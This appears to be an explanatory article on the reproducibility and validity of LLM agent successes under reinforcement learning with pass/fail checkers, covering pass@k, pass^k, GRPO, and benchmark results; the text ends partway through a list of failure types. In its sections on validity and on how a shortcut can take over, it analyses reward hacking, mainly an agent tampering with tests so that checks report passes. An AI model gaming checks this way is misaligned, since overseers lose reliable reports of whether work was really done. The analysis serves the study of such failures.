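# Reproducibility of successes in LLM agents trained on automated task-completion rewards

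## What it means for an agent's success to be reproducible

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps. It issues a command or calls a tool, reads the result, and uses it to choose its next action. Developers now train many such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries a task, a program checks whether it completed the task, and the training procedure makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. Because no person needs to look at the work, the method is easy to run at scale, but it leaves open whether the agent would succeed again and whether it completed the task at all or only passed the check.

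Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than five hundred works, contrast agentic reinforcement learning with the older practice of rewarding a model for one response to one prompt, after which the episode ends. An agent acts many times in an environment that it sees only in part, and the same action can lead to different next states. A repeat of a successful run can therefore diverge from the original at many steps.

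### The training loop on one task

Django is a Python framework for building websites, and its Paginator class splits long lists into pages. One task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems from real projects, is to make a small change to this class so that programmers can loop over the pages directly.

The agent receives the written request and a copy of the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot damage anything outside. It searches for the class, opens files, edits lines, may run some code, and submits. One complete run is an attempt, and the recorded sequence of actions and observations is its trajectory. A checker then runs unit tests that the agent has not seen. These short programs call the changed code and compare its behaviour with what the developers expected. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

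Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, ran this loop on a pool of 7,249 tasks of the same form. In each round, the current model made ten attempts at every sampled task, and the checker scored the finished patches. Intermediate steps earned no reward, but attempts that ran past a set number of steps lost some of theirs. The training procedure then updated the model before the next round. Single-attempt success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 11% to 39%. About nine points of that gain came from a preliminary round of fine-tuning on the model's own passing attempts. Other developers use more attempts per task. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, describes batches of 16 tasks with 64 attempts at each.

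Golubev and colleagues trained their agent with a variant of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same task. Everything the model wrote in an above-average attempt becomes slightly more probable, and everything in a below-average attempt slightly less. If all ten attempts pass, or all ten fail, each one equals the average and the model has nothing to learn from them (length penalties aside), so Golubev and colleagues dropped such groups. The model therefore learns from tasks on which it is still inconsistent. Because the whole attempt gets one score, a lucky guess in the middle of a passing attempt is reinforced as much as the careful edit that followed it.

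### Four things that might recur

An engineer who reports that a success "reproduced" may have repeated any of four things, and a failure means something different in each case.

The kind of reproducibility that matters most to a user is success on a fresh attempt, in which the same agent starts the same task again from a clean environment. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the Paginator task with identical settings, in which the software always took the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one began to search for the class and the other to look through Django's source code more generally. In the first run, the agent searched only one file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory,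 found the right place and passed. When a fresh attempt fails like this after an earlier success, with the environment reset and the checker stable, the earlier success was still real, but the agent's chance of success on the task is below one.

An agent can also reach the same result through different steps on a new attempt. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 synthetic data-repair cases. All three runs ended in the same decision on 84% of cases, but they called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. The 84% may be too high, because the test software filled in a default decision whenever it could not read one from the output, and the logs do not show where it did so. Even so, the gap is wide. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency of outcome and consistency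 of trajectory separately. An auditor may need both, but outcome consistency is the relevant measure of whether success recurs.

A replay executes the recorded actions again in a fresh copy of the environment, without consulting the model. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, took trajectories from ten agents on command-line tasks, replayed each up to the point where the agent first had a complete solution, and ran the official checker there. Of 2,549 replays, 2,498 (98%) yielded a usable verdict. This is good evidence that recorded commands can be run again, but weaker evidence that they produce the same result, because the original attempts were not graded at that point and so left no verdict to compare. For tasks that change data, *Davinci-Tool* (2026) sets a stricter condition and counts a replay only if its final state matches the recorded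 one. A failed replay suggests that the cause is not the model but something missing from the record, such as an outside service or a leftover file. A successful replay shows that the actions suffice, but not that the agent would choose them again.

The terminology is not settled. Khatchadourian uses "replay" for running the agent itself again, and distinguishes a live rerun, in which tools are called again and may respond differently, from a controlled replay, in which the agent receives recorded responses. A controlled replay can run into trouble because the agent may make a request that has no recorded response.

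Regrading means running the checker again on the same finished work. If the verdict changes, the checker is unstable and part of the reward was noise. Golubev and colleagues ran the tests for their candidate tasks 50 times and removed every task whose results varied, usually because of calls to external services or floating-point inaccuracies. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports a similar precaution in an audit of passing patches. When a test appeared to expose a bad patch, the researchers ran that test 20 times against the developers' own solution to avoid blaming the patch for an unstable test.

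Finally, repeating the whole training run from the original model tests the training method. If one trained agent solves its tasks very consistently and a second, trained from the same configuration, does not, the first agent's successes are still as repeatable as before, but the claim that the method produces consistent agents has lost its support. Hu, Huang and colleagues warn in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, part of the documentation of the open-source training library verl, that by default two runs with identical configurations can produce different reward curves. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) mentions one cause. When many attempts run in parallel, the order in which they finish affects which ones share a batch, and so which update the model receives.

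So a reproduction rate, the share of observed successes that happen again, is hard to interpret unless its author says which of these was repeated and what stayed fixed.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

The literature has three standard measures of success on fresh attempts. Pass@1 is the average share of single attempts that pass. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task passes, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses it for programs that unit tests can check. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) added pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts pass, in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. They added it because a business that receives the same request from many customers needs every attempt to succeed, while someone searching for a solution needs only one success among many tries.

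Take one task, and suppose that attempts at it pass independently of each other, each with chance p. Then:

- pass@1 = p
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

If an agent passes a task with probability p = 0.8 on each of k = 5 independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.2^5, or about 0.9997, and the chance of passing all five is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. A reader who sees only one of these numbers will badly misjudge the other.

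The formulas apply to each task separately, so substituting a benchmark-wide average for p gives wrong answers. If Golubev and colleagues' trained agent had a 39% chance on every task, ten attempts would solve 99% of the benchmark at least once. They measured 58.4%, so some tasks must be much easier for the agent than others, and it has almost no chance of solving many of them.

Pass@1 alone is a poor measure of repeatability. An agent that passes each of 100 tasks with probability 0.8 has the same pass@1, 0.8, as one that always passes 80 of them and always fails the other 20. The first agent's pass^5 is 0.33, while the second's pass^5 and pass@5 are both 0.8 because retrying never changes its results. Rabanser and colleagues make the same criticism of average accuracy, which cannot distinguish predictable failure on particular tasks from random failure at the same overall rate. Their measure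 of outcome consistency averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's probability of passing a task. It is 1 for a task that the agent always passes, 0.36 at p = 0.8, and 0 at p = 0.5. It is also 1 for a task that the agent always fails, so high consistency does not imply repeated success, which pass^k measures.

### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation between runs is deliberate. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws one at random. Raising a setting called temperature makes it more likely to draw improbable tokens. Training by GRPO depends on this randomness, because the model would learn nothing from ten identical attempts. Runs still differ at temperature zero, even though the software then always takes the most probable token. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs by DeepSWE-preview, a model fine-tuned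 for programming, and found that the typical pair first differed at token 5 at its usual temperature of 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature zero. Both points are very early in trajectories that are many times longer.

Some of the variation that remains at temperature zero comes from rounding. Computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of the sum. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in running these models, 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1.0 gives a different result if the 1.0 comes second. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show how this affects the output. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; on another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the answers differed from that word on. They ran four models under 12 combinations of graphics-card type, card count and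 batch size (the number of requests processed together). In the worst case, a small reasoning model on competition mathematics, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations in BF16 and zero in a 32-bit format. These models answered each question in a single response, whereas an agent feeds each output into its next step, so a changed token can affect later steps too.

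Batch size is often outside the user's control. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models on his weblog, quotes an analysis in which the company Thinking Machines Lab identifies batch size as the main reason the same prompt can receive different answers. Batch size varies with the load on the server, so an answer can change because other people are using the service.

Some variation also comes from the agent's environment. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer from a hidden script and words its messages differently each time. The database behind the conversation follows fixed rules, so Yao and colleagues can attribute differences in outcomes to the two models' wording. In other settings, a tool that queries live data may return different results the next day, and a tool that writes to a database changes what the next attempt will find unless someone resets the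 database.

Timing matters more than one might expect. *VerlTool* (2025), a framework for training tool-using agents, allows 90 seconds for each interaction with the environment, 300 seconds for computing the reward and 20 minutes for a whole attempt. An attempt that exceeds a limit scores 0. A correct patch on an overloaded machine can therefore fail where the same patch on an idle one would pass, and the developers allot more processor time and memory than the tasks strictly need in order to steady the training. (They also keep timed-out attempts from influencing the update.)

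Timing also prevents agent runs from being made exactly repeatable. The verl library has a mode that makes two training runs agree bit for bit, though it typically reduces throughput by 10 to 30%, and by more if a separate reward model is involved. The mode works only for single responses, and Hu and colleagues give two reasons why it does not extend to agents. The first is that the agent code labels each trajectory with a random identifier. The system uses that label to break ties when it assigns work to one of several copies of the model, and each copy has its own random seed. A programmer could fix this. The second is that an agent pauses between turns while its tools run, and the tools take a slightly different time on every run, so requests reach the model in an order that cannot be set in advance. Hu and colleagues call this inherent to multi-turn agent work.

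For an agent's success to be reproducible in the useful sense, variation between attempts must not change the result. For example, two attempts can differ from the fifth token on and still both repair the Paginator class. Bitwise repetition is a much stricter standard than most people need.

### Repeatable and valid

The discussion so far has assumed that the checker's verdict is correct. A valid success is an attempt that did what the task required, whatever the checker reported. An attempt that passes the check without doing what the task required is a false positive. Combining validity with repeatability gives four cases, illustrated here with examples based on the Paginator task.

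| | Valid | Not valid |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeatable** | Sound skill: on nearly every attempt the agent finds the class and adds a correct method. | Stable exploit: on nearly every attempt the agent alters the test set-up so that all tests report a pass. |
| **Not repeatable** | Lucky solution: one attempt in five happens to search widely enough, and the repair it makes is correct. | Lucky exploit: the agent hard-codes a guessed output, and one guess in twenty matches what the tests expect. |

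All four earn a reward of 1. The exploits are reward hacking, in which an agent earns the reward in a way that the task's designers did not intend. The right-hand column also includes mistakes that the tests miss. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* gives an example from another Django task. The agent's patch passed every test in the files that the benchmark checks but failed a different test by the same developers, because its new encoding no longer worked with Django's older decoding function. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes test results as rewards that "directly reflect functional correctness", which overstates what tests in general can show. Yao and colleagues are more careful about their own checker and say that a full reward may be "necessary but not sufficient". For example, an agent might process a return without the customer's explicit consent, against company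 policy, and still leave the database in the expected state.

Running the agent again helps to separate the rows of the table and removes some invalid successes. *VERSE* (2026), a method for automatically revising the prompts, tools and control code around a fixed model, reruns a training task after a proposed repair passes. If a wrong repair passes by chance with probability q, it passes two independent runs with probability q². The lucky exploit above, which passes one time in twenty, would pass both runs one time in four hundred. A stable exploit has q close to 1, so it would almost always pass both runs. To catch it, someone has to improve the check by adding tests or reading the code.

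Repeatability describes how consistently an agent passes a task, but validity is judged for each attempt, so an agent can have both valid and invalid successes on the same task. Suppose an agent passes 80% of the time, by honest repair on 50% of attempts and by an exploit on the other 30%. Its pass^5 is 0.33, as in the earlier example, but the chance of five valid successes in a row is 0.5^5, about 0.03.

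## Theory: what a reward for passing a check selects

An outcome-only reward depends only on the checker's verdict at the end of an attempt, so over many attempts it averages p, the agent's chance of passing a single attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance of passing all k of them, pass^k, is p^k, which rises with p. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, raises pass^5 from 0.08 to 0.33. Training for more reward should therefore make checked successes more repeatable.

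Davis and Recht (2025) support this argument in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* They show that algorithms that sample several answers, mark each one right or wrong and adjust the model accordingly are each trying to increase the average, over tasks, of some increasing function of the pass chance p. For REINFORCE, the oldest method, the function is p itself, and for GRPO it is close to the arcsine of √p. If the model is flexible enough, all these functions have the same optimum, a pass chance of 1 on every task, where pass^k is also 1. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that if a task's pass chance starts strictly between 0 and 1 and GRPO training settles, the pass chance settles above its starting value. The proof leaves out clipping, GRPO's cap on the size of each update, and assumes that the model can represent any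 distribution of outputs.

Real training stops short of the optimum and uses one set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for every task. It therefore matters how the gains are spread across tasks and what kind of behaviour earned them, but the average reward does not measure either.

### Equal rewards, unequal repeatability

Average reward equals pass@1, so it does not depend on how success is spread over tasks. An agent that passes every task with probability 0.6 gets the same average reward as one that always passes 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, but their pass^5 scores are 0.08 and 0.60. Because p^k is convex in a task's pass rate p, pass^k for a given average reward is lowest when all tasks have the same pass rate and highest when each task is either always passed or always failed.

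Raising a task's pass chance from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.1 to its expected reward, and so does raising it from 0.9 to 1. But the first change adds 0.05 to the task's pass^5, while the second adds 0.41. Training to maximise average reward therefore doesn't favour the second change, even though it improves repeatability about nine times as much.

This does not mean that training will produce the even spread. In the experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO and a simpler related algorithm both pushed the pass rates of individual tasks towards 0 and 1, which gives a higher pass^k for the same average pass rate. That pattern came from how the algorithms learn, and the reward itself did not favor it.

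### What one group of attempts can teach

Researchers call the score that GRPO gives an attempt its advantage: the distance of its reward from the group average, in standard deviations. Let q be the share of attempts in the group that pass. The rewards are all 1 or 0, so their mean is q and their standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). It follows that:

- a pass gets (1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q)
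- a failure gets −q / √(q(1 − q)) = −√(q/(1 − q))

The derivation assumes that the group contains at least one pass and one failure, and it omits the small constant that programmers add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

If one attempt in eight passes, the formula gives that attempt +2.65 and each of the seven failures −0.38. *OR Else* (2026) points out that these numbers depend on the implementation. The success gets +2.47 if the standard deviation is computed by dividing by seven instead of eight, and +0.875 if the implementation doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

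In every version the score depends only on the verdicts. A lone success in a group of eight gets +2.65 whether the agent understood the problem or guessed well. The group's results are little evidence of which happened, because exactly one attempt passes in 14% of groups when the agent's pass rate on the task is 2%, and in 20% of groups when it is 30%.

Luck tends to cancel out over many groups, which is the best reply to the objection. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves a theorem to this effect for models that write out their reasoning before an answer. On average, GRPO favours correct reasoning as long as it leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does.

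Suppose an agent is careful on half its attempts and careless on the other half. Careful attempts pass 50% of the time and careless ones 10%, so the overall pass rate is 30%. In a very large group, every pass gets +1.53, including the careless ones, and every failure gets −0.65. But careless attempts fail 90% of the time, so they average −0.44, while careful attempts average +0.44. Training therefore makes the agent more careful, even though it rewards some lucky guesses. This argument depends on the better method passing more often, and the shortcut discussed below violates that condition.

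A different problem appears as the agent gets better, because it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt passes. At p = 0.9 this happens in 0.9^8, or 43%, of groups of eight, and those groups look the same as they would if p were 1. Yet the agent is still far from dependable on such tasks, and would pass 20 times in a row on only 12% of them.

Training still continues at this stage. At p = 0.9, a further 38% of groups contain exactly one failure, and that failure gets a strongly negative advantage of −2.65. By p = 0.99, however, 92% of groups of eight contain no failure. Larger groups are more likely to include one. With 64 attempts per task, as in the *Nemotron-Cascade 2* batches, only 0.1% of groups contain no failure at p = 0.9, though 53% still contain none at p = 0.99.

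Like Golubev and colleagues, *SENTINEL* (2026), a method for training customer-service agents, discards uniform groups, even though it reports its results as pass^k. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) includes the same rule as a constraint in its training objective. When the checker's verdict is the only reward, discarding these groups loses no training signal, because their advantages are already zero.

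Some developers go further and aim for tasks on which the agent is still erratic. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) steers groups towards a pass rate of 50%, which it treats as the most informative. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives a mathematical basis for this choice by analysing GRPO's expected update for 0/1 rewards, with the task's true pass chance p in place of the group's share. It follows that the update is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), multiplied by a term for how much passing and failing attempts differ. The first factor is 0.5 at p = 0.5, 0.3 at p = 0.9 and 0.1 at p = 0.99. So the training signal per attempt is strongest on tasks with a pass^5 of about 0.03, and it fades over the range in which an agent would become dependable.

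At the bottom of the range, every attempt may fail, which leaves no signal. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 32 of its attempts on more than half of the problems in a large mathematics collection.

*Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) describes an agent version of the problem, in which the starting agent failed all three attempts on 17 of 20 hard tool-use tasks. A larger group of attempts might have included a pass on some of these tasks, since an agent that passes with probability p = 0.2 fails three times in a row about half the time. But until an attempt passes, the outcome reward cannot begin to make success repeatable.

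### How a shortcut can take over

The examples so far have assumed that every pass is a valid success. Suppose instead that the agent can either repair the class in the Paginator task or tamper with the tests. Repairs pass 40% of the time, and all of those passes are valid. Tampering passes 95% of the time but is never valid. At the start, the agent tampers on 2% of attempts, so its overall pass rate is 41% and its rate of valid success is 39%.

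Many training methods restrain the agent from drifting too far from the starting model. They do this by subtracting a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' behaviour differs. To compute it, draw attempts from the trained model, take the logarithm of how many times more probable each one is under the trained model than under the starting model, and average. The divergence is zero if the models behave identically. Training then maximises

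average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Here β = 0.1.

This problem has an exact solution, which gives each possible behaviour its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a form of Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for whole agent trajectories. The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the solution. That divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so only the solution maximises the objective.

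If the agent can choose between the two routes but cannot improve its chance of passing on either one, its average reward stays at 0.40 for an honest repair and 0.95 for the shortcut. By the formula, the odds of taking the shortcut then grow by a factor of exp(0.55/0.1), about 245, from 1:49 to about 5:1. The second column of results below shows this case. The third shows what happens if the agent can also learn which honest repairs pass.

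| | Before training | Optimum, odds on each route fixed | Optimum, agent can learn which attempts pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts using the shortcut | 2% | 83% | 5% |
| Pass rate | 41% | 86% | almost 100% |
| pass^5 | 0.01 | 0.47 | almost 1 |
| Valid success rate | 39% | 7% | 95% |
| Chance of five valid successes in a row | 0.009 | 0.000001 | 0.79 |

With the odds fixed, an auditor who reran the trained agent with the same checker would find it much more reliable than before training. A fresh attempt would pass 86% of the time instead of 41%, and five passes in a row would be roughly forty times as likely, but valid success would have fallen from 39% to 7%. A checker that makes the same mistake every time is enough to cause this, even without any noise.

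The same formula produces the much more encouraging results in the last column. If the agent's own choices determine whether an honest attempt passes, the formula raises the probability of every passing attempt by the same factor. The shortcut keeps its original share of the passes, about one in twenty, and the honest attempts that used to fail disappear. Mroueh's idealised version of GRPO, at its optimum, also raises the probability of all passing outputs by the same factor.

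Which column is closer to real training depends on how far the agent can reduce the honest route's failure rate. Mroueh assumes that a model can represent any distribution of outputs. Such a model could reduce the failure rate easily by learning the passing repair for each task. A real agent meets new tasks and cannot see the hidden tests, and a general habit of tampering may carry over to new tasks more easily than thousands of separate repairs do. That is a reason to take the middle column seriously, but experiments are needed to measure how much this happens.

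The result is also sensitive to β and to how common the shortcut is at the start. In the middle column, the shortcut's share would be 24% with β = 0.2 and over 99.9% with β = 0.05. If the shortcut had started a hundred times rarer, at 0.02% of attempts, its share at β = 0.1 would be only about 5%.

Some developers use no KL penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* drops it to encourage exploration, and Qu and colleagues leave it out by default. If each route's odds of passing the check are fixed, an optimal policy without the penalty would use the shortcut every time. Mroueh considers program-based rewards less prone to reward hacking than learned ones, but cites earlier work in which hacking occurred when the KL penalty was weak.

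GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so it would not reproduce these percentages exactly, but it changes the agent in the same direction as the middle column. In a very large group from the starting agent, the average advantage is +1.10 for shortcut attempts and −0.02 for honest ones. The theorem about correct reasoning applies in reverse here because the invalid method passes more often. Initially, 85% of groups of eight would contain no shortcut attempt, so shortcuts might spread slowly at first.

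### Objectives that favour different tasks

If average reward ignores how success is spread across tasks, one remedy is to train on a different quantity. Most candidates average some function of p, the probability of passing a task's check on one attempt, over tasks. They can be compared by the weight they give to a small improvement on one task, which is the slope of the function at that task's current p. Assuming 0/1 verdicts and independent attempts, the slope is k(1 − p)^(k−1) for pass@k (at least one of k attempts passes) and k p^(k−1) for pass^k (all k attempts pass).

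*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares several objectives in this way. It also proposes an objective that approximates the average logarithm of p and so weights tasks by roughly 1/p. The table makes this comparison for three tasks, with k = 5. Only the differences within a row matter, because a change in the training step size rescales the whole row.

| Objective | Weight | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
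|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward (pass@1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Logarithm of p | 1/p | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| pass@5 | 5(1 − p)^4 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.0005 |
| pass^5 | 5p^4 | 0.0005 | 0.31 | 3.3 |

GRPO is unusual in giving extra weight both to tasks the model almost always solves and to tasks it almost never solves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to the division by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all attempts at a task get the same verdict. In theory, the extra weight on nearly solved tasks should help repeatability, but much of it is lost in small groups because many of them contain no failure. For a task at p = 0.99, Davis and Recht's formula gives a weight of 2.6 with groups of eight, compared with 10 in the limit of very large groups.

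These weights matter when tasks compete for the same parameters or training ends early, but they would not matter if a model could reach a pass chance of 1 on every task. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the functions to p itself.

#### Training on pass@k

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) gives the usual reason for training on pass@k, which is that users often sample several answers and keep one that works. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) adds that training on single attempts leads a model to settle on its most confident response and stop exploring.

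*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) explains that the objective gives an attempt credit for what it adds to its group. With 0/1 rewards, a pass adds something only if the other k − 1 attempts all fail, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1). Once an agent passes a task most of the time, another pass therefore gets almost no credit on average. At k = 5, raising p from 0.6 to 1 adds only 0.01 to the task's pass@5 but 0.92 to its pass^5.

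Pass@k training can even lower pass@1. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced an unbiased estimator of the pass@k update that uses a group of k or more attempts, and its code-generation experiments showed a trade-off between pass@k and pass@1. This is puzzling at first, because on any single task, raising the success probability p raises both.

In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) show that the conflict between pass@k and pass@1 arises only when training averages over tasks. Tasks share parameters, so an update that helps one can harm another, which they call negative interference. Pass@k training gives most of its weight to tasks that the model rarely solves. If improving those tasks harms the ones it usually solves, the combined update can raise pass@k while lowering pass@1.

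Two tasks are enough to show the effect. One starts at p = 0.9 and the other at p = 0.1, and an update raises the harder task to 0.11 but lowers the easier one to 0.87. Averaged over both tasks:

- pass@1 falls from 0.50 to 0.49
- pass@5 rises from 0.70 to 0.72
- pass^5 falls from 0.30 to 0.25

Training on pass@5 would accept this update. It would make the agent less repeatable, and pass@1 would understate the damage.

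Barakat and colleagues expect pass@1 and pass@k to conflict when some tasks work against the average improvement in pass@1 and pass@k gives those tasks enough weight to outweigh the others. If all the conflicting tasks are harder than all the rest, the two objectives always conflict above some value of k, though the researchers say this assumption may not hold.

Their measurements suggest that such conflicts occur in language models. One test used 86 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter model almost never solved and 464 that it nearly always solved. Improvement on the hard problems tended to conflict with the average improvement, and when the problems were weighted as in pass@k, the objectives conflicted overall. The test left out problems of medium difficulty and looked at only one layer of the model, so the conflict may be weaker in ordinary training.

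More direct evidence comes from Barakat and colleagues, who trained a small mathematics model on pass@8 in five separate runs. On held-out problems, pass@8 rose by 1.65 percentage points on average and pass@1 fell by 2.40. The model answered each problem in a single response, so it is still unknown whether the trade-off is larger or smaller for agents.

Favouring hard tasks does not always have this drawback. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in tests on larger mathematics models, its objective matched or beat GRPO on pass@1 and usually improved pass@k. However, a large weight does not help with a task that the model never solves, because there is no success to reinforce. When Qu and colleagues trained on very hard problems with pass@k objectives, the share that the model could solve was no higher than with ordinary training, and larger values of k gave worse results.

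#### Training on pass^k

Davis and Recht's analysis shows that one could also train on pass^k directly. They give a way to score attempts so that training increases any chosen polynomial in p whose degree is at most the number of attempts in the group. This includes p^k whenever the group has at least k attempts.

In a simple version, a passing attempt earns credit in proportion to the share of possible sets of k − 1 other attempts from its group that contain only passes. This is the opposite of pass@k, because a pass counts only if the other attempts in the set also pass.

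However, such training would neglect tasks the agent cannot yet do. With k = 5 and groups of eight attempts, no attempt earns credit unless at least five pass. At p = 0.1, that happens in about one group in 2,300. An agent that starts weak on most tasks would learn almost nothing from them, and if tasks interfere with each other, it might get worse at them while perfecting the few it already does well. A developer could try to avoid this by training on average reward first and switching to pass^k later, but would then need large groups to catch the remaining failures.

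*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) trains a measure of how consistent an agent's repeated trajectories are and uses it as a reward during fine-tuning. Its evaluation is small, with eight runs on each of eight test cases per benchmark. Rewarding consistency is also limited because, as noted earlier, an agent that always fails is consistent too.

A pass^k objective would not remove the shortcut either, because it uses the same checker. In the example with fixed odds, the overall pass rate rises from 41% to 86% as the agent shifts to tampering. The pass^5 weight on the task grows about nineteenfold over that range, so the incentive to tamper increases as the exploit becomes more dependable.

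## Repeated trials: how often successes recur

An agent's average reward doesn't show how its successes are spread across tasks. To measure that, researchers run the agent repeatedly on the same tasks from the same starting point and count the passes. They have done this for business workflows, software repairs and customer-service requests, with three to twenty attempts per task.

### Twenty attempts at each of 507 tasks

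Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe ThinkingBox-Bench, a benchmark of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consultancy. They ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, or 10,140 attempts per model.

Microsoft's blog post about the benchmark, *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. The agent has to ask for the booking reference, add the preference to the booking and close the support ticket with the right resolution. The checker then compares the final database with a stored correct version. The agent fails if it tells the guest that the request is in place but leaves the preference field empty, or if it changes unrelated records.

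Every attempt starts from the same records. The software launches fresh copies of the tool servers for each attempt and shuts them down afterwards, so nothing carries over to the next. The agent's output and the customer's wording still vary. The agent samples its output at temperature 1.0, and a second language model, here GPT-5.4-mini, plays the customer, as in τ-bench.

The simulated customer occasionally invents facts, which could make an otherwise sound attempt fail. In an audit of 19,390 customer replies, two language-model judges flagged 6.3% as unsupported or contradictory. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged replies, so invented facts probably explain a small part of the variation.

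The table gives the results for five of the models, none of which Li and colleagues trained themselves.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 as reported | Tasks passed 20 of 20 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 |
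| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 | 54 |

Li and colleagues use the term "discovery-reliability gap" for the difference between how many tasks a model passes at least once and how many it passes every time. The gap is very wide for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, which passed nine in ten of the 507 tasks at least once but only 38 every time.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 score within a point of each other on pass@1, but Astra is much more consistent. Its 20 attempts all had the same result on 378 tasks, compared with 99 for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once, 476 to Astra's 360. Kimi-K3 is therefore more useful to someone who can pick out a correct result, while Astra is more useful when every attempt takes effect immediately, as with a refund.

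These differences cannot be credited to reinforcement learning. The models come from different developers and differ in size, data and training all at once, and the comparison includes no version of Claude Opus 5 from before its reward training. (Li and colleagues also trained models of their own on similar tasks, which allows a more direct comparison.)

The results also depend on the checker. On 477 of the tasks, it checks only the database, so an agent that makes the right changes but misinforms the customer still passes. Each task has only one accepted final state. Li and colleagues inspected every task by hand and excluded those with conflicting resolutions, which should reduce wrong verdicts, but repeating the trials would not reveal any that remain.

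#### Two ways to estimate pass^20

Li and colleagues calculated the reported pass^20 figures by averaging (c/20)^20, where c is the number of times an agent passed a task in 20 attempts, instead of using the unbiased estimate. The unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only passes. For k = 20 there is only one possible set, so the estimate is 1 if the agent passed every time and 0 otherwise, which they considered too coarse for weak models.

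Li and colleagues' estimate of pass^20 is biased upwards. On a task with p = 0.9, the true chance of 20 passes in a row is 12%, but their estimate would average 26%. The effect also appears in real data for GPT-5.4, which passed 128 tasks every time, or 25.25% of the benchmark. Microsoft reports 25.25% as the model's pass^20, while Li and colleagues report 30.62% for the same model with the same 128 tasks passed every time.

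Claude Opus 5's reported 47.53% matches 241/507, so that row seems to use the stricter method. The counts of tasks passed in all 20 attempts are therefore safer for comparing models. A smaller k would also help, since 20 attempts give a reasonably fine unbiased estimate of pass^5.

#### How attempts fail

Li and colleagues sorted the failed attempts into four types. The shares are averages over 14 models.

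- **Tool usage (79.9%).** A tool returns an error or a lookup finds nothing, and the agent doesn't recover.
- **Wrong state update (10.3%).** The agent changes a record, but the result is not what the task required.
- **Incomplete user resolution (7.0%).** The agent acts, but leaves a question open, contradicts itself or skips a required confirmation.
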